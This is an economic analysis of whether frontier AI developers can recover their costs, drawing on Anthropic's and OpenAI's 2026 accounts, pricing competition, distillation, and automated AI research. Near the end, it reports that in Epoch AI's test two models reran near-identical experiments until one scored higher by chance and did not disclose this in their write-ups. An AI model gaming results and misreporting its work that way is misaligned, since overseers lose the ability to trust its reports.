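Anthropic's filings show a developer's finances more directly. Its revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025, and it exceeded that in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The quarterly figures here come from Sacra's *Anthropic* and from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which notes that the interim accounts are unaudited. The first-quarter operating loss and the compute costs for the first two quarters are derived from other figures in these sources.

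| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | +$974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$567 million |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | −$1.3 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. Anthropic gave two main reasons for its third-quarter operating loss. It used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

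Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that leaves out both the donations and employees' pay in shares. On that measure its margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Leaving out the donations is reasonable for judging whether the models cover their costs, but leaving out share-based pay is harder to justify, because without it a company would probably have to pay its researchers more cash.

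The net loss was $23.3 billion for the third quarter and $104 billion for the nine months, much larger than the operating loss. Nearly all the difference came from convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. When the shares become more valuable, the company owes the holder more and has to record the increase as a loss. These changes in value accounted for $21.9 billion of the third-quarter net loss and $94.3 billion of the nine-month net loss. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributed the third-quarter net loss largely to computing costs, but those costs are already included in the operating loss, which was only $567 million.

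The same caution applies to earlier years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported net losses of almost $42 billion in 2025 and about $8.3 billion in 2024. The 2025 loss is more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total spending that year, so most of it can't be the cost of developing and running models.

Cash is a better measure of whether Anthropic can keep going. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a $2 billion outflow a year earlier. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, plus $14.8 billion of available credit. Mowshowitz observed in October that it still had most of the money it had ever raised.

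Sales have also grown faster than computing costs. In the first nine months of 2025 Anthropic earned 58 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. A year later it earned $1.77, although its compute spending had more than quadrupled. In Amodei's example, by contrast, the company falls further behind as it grows. R, the income earned on the way to AGI, has therefore recently come close to covering Anthropic's current spending on the attempt.

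In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, but the company has signed contracts that depend on growth continuing for years.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss still widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which summarised figures the Wall Street Journal obtained from an investor document. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of sales, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. The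 adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which would bring the total to $13.5 billion.

OpenAI would need to slightly more than double its sales to break even on the adjusted measure, even if its costs stopped rising, which is unlikely. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling every year, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for 2026.

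Comparing the two companies' sales is a little unfair to OpenAI. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a cost. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger but doesn't change its operating result, so it can't explain why Anthropic is near break-even while OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue.

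OpenAI's more recent sales figures are less certain. In October it reported annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of about $50 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that this was $20 billion below what the company had told investors a month earlier. The October figure is still well above the third-quarter rate of $40 billion, but the gap is a reason to rely more on a company's recorded revenue than on its projections.

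### The revenue needed to meet the commitments

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, including about $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion came from the first version of the filing, a week earlier.

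Anthropic's revenue has to cover other costs as well as compute. In the third quarter the company spent $17.5 billion, of which about $5.7 billion, or a third of revenue, went to staff, sales and everything else besides compute and the donation charges. If that share stays the same, Anthropic needs about $1.50 of revenue for each dollar of compute to break even.

On this basis Anthropic needs about $105 billion of revenue in the first twelve months. Its third-quarter sales ran at $68 billion a year, and Sacra estimates that they had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. To cover everything due before 2031, it needs around $670 billion over four and a quarter years, an average of $158 billion a year. Growth of a little over 40% a year from the third-quarter level would be enough, and Anthropic grew by more than that in the third quarter alone. It would still have to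 use some of its cash in the first year while sales caught up.

If sales stayed at the third-quarter level instead, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. After other costs, it would have $192 billion to pay for $447.5 billion of commitments. Its current cash and investments would cover about half of the $255 billion gap. To cover the rest, it would have to borrow, sell more shares or renegotiate the commitments. The commitments due after 2030 are less of a problem because they average about $30 billion a year, less than Anthropic was already spending on compute in late 2026.

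Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Contracts for future sales came to $13.8 billion at the end of September, a fifth of what the company owes over the next year. Usage-based sales made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers can reduce their use or switch to another model. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue, so losing one or two of them would noticeably reduce it.

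The calculation also assumes that Anthropic buys only the compute it has already committed to buy, which averages about $116 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030. But its compute spending is quadrupling each year and was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. One more year at that pace would take it to about $160 billion a year. To keep scaling up its models at the recent rate, Anthropic will have to sign much larger contracts, and it will need more revenue to pay for them.

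The calculation for OpenAI is rougher and depends heavily on when its payments fall due. Michael Parekh's newsletter put its compute commitments at $750 billion in September 2026. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost $75 billion a year. OpenAI would then need about $112 billion of annual revenue, assuming it could get its other costs down to the same share of sales as Anthropic's. On the same assumption, spreading the payments over five years would require $225 billion of annual revenue, four and a half times the annualised revenue that OpenAI reported in October.

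## How much of the gain a developer can keep

A technology can be worth trillions of dollars to the world and very little to the company that makes it, because competition passes the gain on to customers through lower prices. In the investment condition, s is the fraction of the gain that the developer keeps. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) gives the best-known estimate of that fraction for past innovations, about 2.2%.

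Nordhaus didn't add up the profits from individual inventions. He looked at how profits moved with productivity in American business, excluding farming, between 1948 and 2001. If innovators had kept most of what their innovations saved, profits would have climbed along with productivity. They barely did, so most of the savings must have reached customers. He estimated that innovators kept around 7% of the gain at first and that this share then shrank by about 20% a year. For a technology whose total gain is the same every year, the share kept over its whole life is

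s = s₀ × r ÷ (r + d)

where s₀ is the initial share, d is the rate at which it shrinks and r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10%, Nordhaus's inputs give 2.3%, close to his own figure.

In the earlier example, AGI costs $1 trillion to develop and is worth $50 trillion. A developer that kept 2.2% would receive $1.1 trillion and need a 91% chance of success to break even. That required chance is somewhat too high, because Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on investment, whereas s also includes the profit that pays back the $1 trillion.

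His figure is also an average over every kind of innovation, including many that a competitor could copy by looking at the product. A frontier model runs on its developer's own servers, and few companies can afford to train one, so the developer's initial share could be far above 7%. But that share could shrink much faster than 20% a year. A developer that kept half the gain at first, and then lost half of its remaining share each year, would keep only 8.3% overall.

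There is little direct evidence on AI, and it is disputed. *What AI is actually worth*, a blog post by stevenc81, describes a Stanford estimate that Americans got about $97 billion of value from generative AI in 2024, while the companies behind it took in about $7 billion of American revenue. On those numbers, revenue was about 7% of the combined total. The blogger thinks the estimate of value is five to ten times too high, which would raise the companies' share to between 27% and 42%. These shares are before costs, though, and OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money that year, so the share they kept was probably below zero under either estimate.

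### Why interchangeable systems might earn nothing

The argument that AGI developers won't profit from AGI starts from the premise that if one system can do any intellectual job, any equally general system can too. Frontier developers already use similar chips and train on much of the same public text, so their main differences are in software. Once AI systems do the research, each developer's AI should find roughly the same improvements. Customers would then have no reason to pay more for one developer's system than for another's, and the price would fall towards the cost of inference. The cost of training wouldn't hold the price up, because each developer would already have spent that money and would rather sell at a small margin than not at all.

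Suppose two developers, A and B, sell identical systems. Each task costs $2 to run and is worth $10 to the customer. If A charges $8, B can charge $7.90 and take every customer. A then does the same to B, and the undercutting stops only when the price reaches $2. The table compares that outcome with what happens if A has no rival, if its system is better, or if its system costs less to run. Where A has an advantage, it charges just under the price shown.

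| Situation | A's price | Total gain per task | A's profit per task | Share kept by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has no rival | $10 | $8 | $8 | 100% |
| A and B are identical | $2 | $8 | $0 | 0% |
| A's work is worth $11 | $3 | $9 | $1 | 11% |
| A's work is worth $18 | $10 | $16 | $8 | 50% |
| A's running cost is $1 | $2 | $9 | $1 | 11% |

A's profit depends on how far it is ahead of B, however valuable the task is. When A's work is worth $11, B can offer customers at most $8 of benefit by selling at cost. A can then charge just under $3, which leaves customers slightly more than $8 of benefit, and win every sale. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model, where a small advantage in ability lets the leader price its rivals out. "Winner-take-all" can therefore be misleading, because the winner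 may take all the customers and still keep only a ninth of the gain, as in this example.

In 2024 the market looked much like the second row of the table. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found that users comparing answers would prefer OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked developer's only about 58% of the time. It also reported that many observers believed the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

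A developer might avoid this price war by using its AGI in its own business instead of selling access to it. For example, it could design and sell drugs. But a rival with an equally good system could design competing drugs, so the developer would need something else to protect its profit, such as a patent.

### What could keep rivals behind

Training a frontier model is very expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap, so large developers have lower average costs. Korinek and Vipra argue that this limits how many developers the market can support. Suppose customers pay the industry $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year. At most three developers can cover their costs. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while the industry's surplus over running costs only doubles, at most two can. Korinek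 and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster.

Scarce compute can also stop a price war. Suppose the customers in the two-seller example want a billion tasks a year, but each developer has enough chips for only 400 million. Neither developer gains by undercutting the other, because it couldn't serve the customers it won, so both can charge close to $10. But a developer making $8 on each task would pay nearly $8 for the chips to do one more, so much of the gain may go to the chip makers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the quarterly revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

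Customers provide a developer with data as well as money. Their corrections and conversations can help train the next model, which may attract more customers. Korinek and Vipra consider this a real advantage but not the main source of better models. They cite work by Joshua Gans showing that customer data can even favour the developer that is behind, if each extra piece of data is worth much less than the last. Habit and the inconvenience of switching may matter more. A company that has connected a coding agent to its software, set its permissions and written tests around its quirks has to redo some of that work if it switches. A bank or hospital may also need a supplier it can hold legally responsible, which it doesn't get with a downloaded model.

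The strongest force towards monopoly would be a self-reinforcing lead. A developer with the best AI can use it to do research, and so build the next model sooner than its rivals. Korinek and Vipra argue that the leader could keep increasing its lead if further progress doesn't become too difficult.

Recursive self-improvement is also supposed to make every developer's system alike, and the two predictions can't both be right at the same time. Which one holds depends largely on whether progress has a ceiling. If there is a best way to build these systems, followers will eventually find it too, and the leader will be unable to improve on it. Until then, the faster progress is, the further behind a given delay leaves the followers. A developer that is six months behind may have a slightly worse product when progress is slow and an obsolete one when it is fast.

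Early leads have not lasted so far. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. But AI systems did little of the research for most of that period, so this is weak evidence about what will happen when they do most of it.

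### Falling prices and open-weight models

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked token prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can use hundreds of models through one connection. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. A developer can avoid the fall in prices only by continually replacing its models with better ones.

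Much of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Any company with enough chips can sell access to one, and more than 20 companies host some popular ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability.

They have also stayed close to the frontier. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the o1 preview. In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which ranked third on an index of general ability compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

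But Kimi K3 wasn't cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, and the model used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. In Taboga's comparison, running the whole index cost $2,437 on Kimi K3, only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. It cost $712 on GLM-5.2, a somewhat less capable open-weight model from Z.ai. A developer near the frontier can evidently charge more, even if it plans to give its model away. Moonshot also lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, and paused new subscriptions within days.

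A few days after Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the index. A leading developer can keep charging a premium if it always has a better model ready, but it has to pay to develop each one.

One cheap way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3. If each exchange had averaged 5,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, the collection would have cost $1.2 million, compared with the billions that frontier developers spend on research.

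Taboga gives two reasons to doubt that copying is as easy as this suggests. Developers can hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy. And a model that learns only from another's successful work may not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a chance ε of going wrong at each step, and can't recover, its chance of failing a task with T steps is

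1 − (1 − ε)^T

A model with a 1% chance of error per step fails about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. Imitators should therefore do worst on long projects, which customers are also likely to pay most for. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. Either distillation transfers more than this calculation implies, or Moonshot did a lot of its own training. A rival can combine distillation with its own training, so distillation could shorten its delay considerably without replacing its research.

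### Whether customers switch

In *Demand for LLMs*, Andrey Fradkin (2025) studied how customers on OpenRouter responded to new models released in early 2025. They adopted the models within weeks, but often kept using a competitor's as well. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, while use of rival developers' models showed no obvious change. Claude also stayed popular even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and did better on a coding benchmark. Customers may have seen qualities in Claude that the benchmark didn't measure, or they may have built their tools around it.

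Demirer and colleagues later found that, among firms using Microsoft's cloud, the share using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those using multiple models still used a single model for over 90% of their work, so they seem to have been trying alternatives rather than dividing their work among suppliers.

Even companies selling access to the same open-weight model charged very different prices. When one cut its price by 10%, its sales rose by only a little more than 10%, whereas in the two-seller example the cheaper seller would have made all the sales. This is a short-run estimate, and Demirer and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of price from other influences. But it suggests that AI may not sell quite like a commodity even when the product is identical.

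Developers can lose market share in a growing market without losing many customers, because the new work can go elsewhere. The table uses Taboga's estimates of weekly traffic on OpenRouter. The four companies are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the figures exclude their open-weight models.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Four US companies' closed models, trillion tokens | Their share |
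|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Between January and July 2026, the four companies' traffic nearly tripled, but their share of all traffic fell sharply. Their share of spending probably fell less. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones in 2025. If the same price ratio held between these four companies and everyone else in 2026, their share of spending would have fallen from about 91% to 64%.

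Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026) reported that the investment bank Jefferies is much more pessimistic. Jefferies thinks the most likely long-term result is heavy losses for American investors as cheaper Chinese models take over the market. Some customers have already moved. Lindy, a startup, reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But OpenRouter's data probably overstates how quickly the rest of the market will move, because OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy and its data doesn't cover ChatGPT subscriptions or most large companies' direct contracts.

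The leading developers' accounts also suggest that they are not in a pure commodity market, where prices would fall to running costs. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had a gross margin of around 30% in late 2025. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, including compute for research, so it had at least 42% of its revenue left after paying for the compute that served its customers. Both companies can charge well above running cost, but after paying for research and staff, neither has so far kept much of the gain as profit.

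### When the winner would take all

The market in 2026 is somewhere between a monopoly and a commodity market, and it varies by type of work. On OpenRouter, programmers use some of the most capable models, while translators use much weaker ones. Search-engine marketers pay an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, and translators pay $0.17. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, suggests that this division will persist. In the model it describes, customers with little at stake move to cheap open-weight systems, and those with a lot at stake stay with premium ones.

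A kind of work becomes a commodity once several developers' systems can do it well enough that customers won't pay for anything better. AGI would make a lot of work a commodity. If a system can already prepare a tax return without errors, for example, a more intelligent one has little to add. If five companies sold AGI, each might therefore earn very little from it. Superintelligence might be different, because in some work, such as research, a better answer can be worth far more than a good one. A company that was the only one with superintelligence could then keep a large share of the value it adds.

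One developer could win most of the market only if its rivals stayed far enough behind for customers to notice and it had enough compute to serve everyone. It would also have to stop others from distilling its models, or improve so fast that the copies were always out of date. Recursive self-improvement could bring all this about, but developers are still far from achieving it.

A commodity market wouldn't hurt every developer equally. Taboga notes that when free software spread in the 1990s, much of the profit moved to companies that sold related services, such as hosting and support. Google could similarly earn little from AGI itself and still profit from renting out the data centres that run it. Share prices after Kimi K3's release only partly fit this idea. Z.ai and MiniMax, which depend on selling models, fell by 35% and 17%, while Alibaba and Tencent hardly moved. But Alphabet, Google's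 parent, fell by 6.5%, more than futures contracts tied to the value of OpenAI or Anthropic did. A general fall in chip stocks and news of war make all these movements hard to interpret.

The first developer to build AGI might not keep its lead long enough to recover its costs. Suppose AGI is worth $5 trillion a year, and the first developer keeps half of that for two years before rivals catch up and competition removes its profit. If the world adopts AGI immediately, the lead has a present value of $4.3 trillion, or 8.7% of the total gain. If adoption instead rises evenly over ten years, the same lead is worth only $640 billion, or 1.9% of the total, because most of the gain comes after rivals have caught up. The developer would then lose money on a successful $1 trillion project, unless it had earned enough during development or its early customers stayed with it.

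## Why build general or superhuman systems instead of specialised ones

If a company could lose money even after building AGI, it might do better to build a specialised system. Such systems do one kind of work, like reading X-rays or checking invoices, and cost far less to develop.

### The case for specialised tools

Most companies that use AI don't need the most capable models. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a competent data scientist won't use a sophisticated model where a simple one will do. A simple model usually costs less to run. A narrow model is also easier to test, because its developer has only a few tasks to check before each release, while nobody can write a complete set of checks for a system that is supposed to do everything.

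Making a model larger also brings diminishing returns. A language model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, tends to fall as a power of the model's size. If loss is proportional to size^(−0.1), for example, a model ten times as large has about 21% less loss. The next tenfold increase costs much more and removes only about 21% of the remaining loss.

The post adds that people may keep a comparative advantage in planning. Most firms should then hire people and buy technology that complements them.

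These are better reasons for a customer not to buy AGI than for a developer not to build it. A developer only needs enough customers with harder problems, for whom a small improvement can matter a great deal. For example, on a hundred-step task that any mistake would ruin, halving the 1% error rate at each step considered earlier raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%. So diminishing returns in loss don't have to mean diminishing returns in sales. The post acknowledges that the best software product can earn far more than the second best.

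In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler made a more ambitious case for specialisation, arguing that a large collection of AI services could do everything expected of AGI, including developing new services. Each service would complete a defined task using limited time and resources. AI research could work the same way, with some systems proposing designs and others training or testing them, while people decide what to build. On this account, a company could sell superhuman work without building an agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

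The physicist Anthony Aguirre also favours tools, but mainly for safety reasons. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that society should not build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that tools could provide most of the benefits people want from AI. Yet *Keep the Future Human* also explains why companies might prefer to build AGI. Ordinary AI can make workers more productive and even displace some of them, but AGI could replace them one for one. According to Aguirre, AI companies believe that people won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but that an employer will pay that much to replace a worker.

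### Spreading one training cost over many uses

A general system costs more to develop, but its developer has to develop it only once. Suppose it costs G, while a specialised system for each use costs S. The general system also costs e more to run per job, and each use involves q jobs over the system's life. Building the general system is the cheaper way to cover n uses if

n > G ÷ (S − q × e)

With G at $10 billion, S at $50 million and e at 10 cents, whether the general system is cheaper depends on how many jobs each use involves. At a million jobs per use, it is cheaper once it covers just over 200 uses. At 400 million, it has to cover more than 1,000. At 500 million, the extra running cost cancels the saving on development, so the general system never becomes cheaper.

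Specialised systems should therefore do best at work that customers repeat on an enormous scale, such as screening card payments. A general system has the advantage across thousands of less common jobs, including many for which nobody would pay to develop a specialised system.

The formula also understates the case for generality, because it assumes that training for one use doesn't help with another. A model that reviews contracts needs to understand ordinary language and a good deal about business, and much of that knowledge also helps in answering customers' complaints. The developer of a specialised contract model would have to pay for some of this general training anyway. Adapting a general model will often be cheaper, and the company selling the specialised tool then becomes a customer of the company building towards AGI.

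### Whether agents outcompete tools

A general system could still be a tool that only gives advice and leaves people to act on it. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that such tools would lose out to agents, which act on their own.

Branwen argues, in part, that people slow the work down. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the AI takes one minute on each. If a person spends ten minutes approving every step, the job takes 220 minutes instead of 20. If the AI then becomes ten times as fast, the job takes two minutes without approvals but still takes 202 with them. The faster the AI gets, the more of its advantage the customer gives up by keeping a person involved.

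Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to try and how long to spend on a problem, whereas a passive system has to learn from whatever its developers give it. A company that restricts its AI to giving advice might therefore get worse advice.

Approvals have some value, though. In the example, a reviewer paid $60 an hour adds $200 to the cost of each job. The review is still worth paying for if it prevents more than $200 of damage per job on average, as it easily could in medicine or banking. Branwen's argument is strongest where mistakes are easy to find and reverse, as they are in a lot of programming.

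In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered systems that outperform the best people at important work, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. As one premise of his argument about the danger from AI, he gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build such systems if they became feasible by 2070. Many valuable tasks seem to require planning, and systems that plan might also be the easiest to develop with the methods available. His estimate leaves a 20% chance that the incentives would not be strong, as might happen in a world like Drexler's.

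### Which way the market has moved

The market has since moved towards general models that work as agents, especially in programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributed Anthropic's growth largely to business demand for Claude's coding abilities.

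Customers with simpler needs, such as the translators on OpenRouter, buy cheaper models. But these are usually smaller general-purpose models, so the purchases are only weak evidence for specialisation.

Drexler's prediction has been more accurate about how people use the systems. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. This is fairly close to a service with a defined task, except that one general model now supplies many of the services.

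Experience inside OpenAI also suggests that AI can command a high price without replacing workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000, on top of the researcher's salary. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so few outside customers may be willing to spend as much. But if supervised agents are worth even a fraction of that to other highly paid workers, a developer can collect some of the revenue expected from AGI before building it. That would make the work leading up to AGI more profitable, but reduce how much revenue AGI itself would add.

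### What automated research is worth to a developer

Superintelligence needs a separate justification, because many customers would be satisfied with AGI. The developer itself would still want better AI, which it could use to speed up its own research. It gets this benefit without selling anything, so competition can't immediately force it to pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices.

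Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses "closing the loop" for the stage at which agents can build and train models themselves. Mowshowitz uses the same phrase for the plan that, on his reading of the stock filing, Anthropic needs to keep up with its rivals.

The saving on researchers' pay is too small to explain companies' interest in these systems. Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in 2025 on staff and other costs besides compute. Even if AI had eliminated all of that spending, the company would have saved less than three weeks of its current revenue.

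Saving time is worth much more. GPT-5 took four months and $5 billion of research, and earned back only about $1.5 billion in its three months in the lead. If automated research had halved the time needed, at the same monthly spending, GPT-5 would have cost $2.5 billion and come out two months earlier. The table shows how much of the cost it would have earned back before a rival overtook it.

| Situation | Research cost | Months in the lead | Gross profit in that time | Share of cost recovered |
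|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pace | $5 billion | 3 | $1.5 billion | 30% |
| Only OpenAI is twice as fast | $2.5 billion | 5 | $2.5 billion | 100% |
| Rivals are twice as fast too | $2.5 billion | 1.5 | $0.75 billion | 30% |

If automated research speeds up only OpenAI, a model that would have lost money breaks even. But if it speeds up every developer, each model costs half as much and stays in the lead for half as long, leaving OpenAI no better off than before. Automated research is therefore worth far more to a company that gets it first, or does it better, than to one that only keeps up. Customers gain in either case because they get better models sooner.

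Coding agents are useful for AI research and are also what many customers want to buy, so a developer can improve both its research and its sales with the same investment. The forum post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* draws too sharp a line between the two when it claims that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and that automating other work matters mainly as a way to raise or earn money. Some investors are now backing automated research more directly. The Information reported that the startup Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million to pursue it, and that another, Ricursive, had raised $300 million for AI tools that design AI chips.

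### How much AI research AI can do

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. The Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL, reported that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but didn't do any part of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time.

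Leading a quarter of the work doesn't make research a quarter faster, or four times faster. If AI did a share a of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a)

At 26% the factor is only 1.35. Doubling the pace would require AI to do half the work, and a tenfold increase would require 90%. The actual effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, since its experiments take time and need scarce compute. The formula mainly shows that the last tasks left to people become very important. OpenAI expects this too, and notes that compute may also limit research more as other obstacles shrink.

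Anthropic's results are most impressive where someone has already set the goal. The company regularly gives Claude the code for training a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

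In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

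Epoch AI's October 2026 test was less encouraging. As Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the aim was to see whether AI could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had never seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. (GPUs are the chips most commonly used for training.)

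GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and leaving out gains from rerunning experiments. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and neither model's write-up was candid about this. If a person has to check every result for this problem, automated research saves much less time.

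Newer models probably knew the human method from their training data, but they also fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several bad results. This suggests that these systems still struggle to carry out difficult ideas, as well as to come up with them. The test covers only one discovery, though, and Owen and Bye say recent models did far better than models would have a year earlier.

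AI can speed up a company's research well before it can make discoveries alone. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data for mid-August to late October 2026 that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR had confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and that its best guess was the use of AI in research.

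Anthropic had been more cautious in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR thought Anthropic's public account understated the acceleration. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, because METR looked at the change over a year, while Anthropic looked at the difference AI makes to its current work. METR also warned that the doubling might not extend to messier tasks that are hard to grade. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

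OpenAI's evidence is similar. In mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a member of its research staff worked. But someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the company used agents very little for high-level planning.

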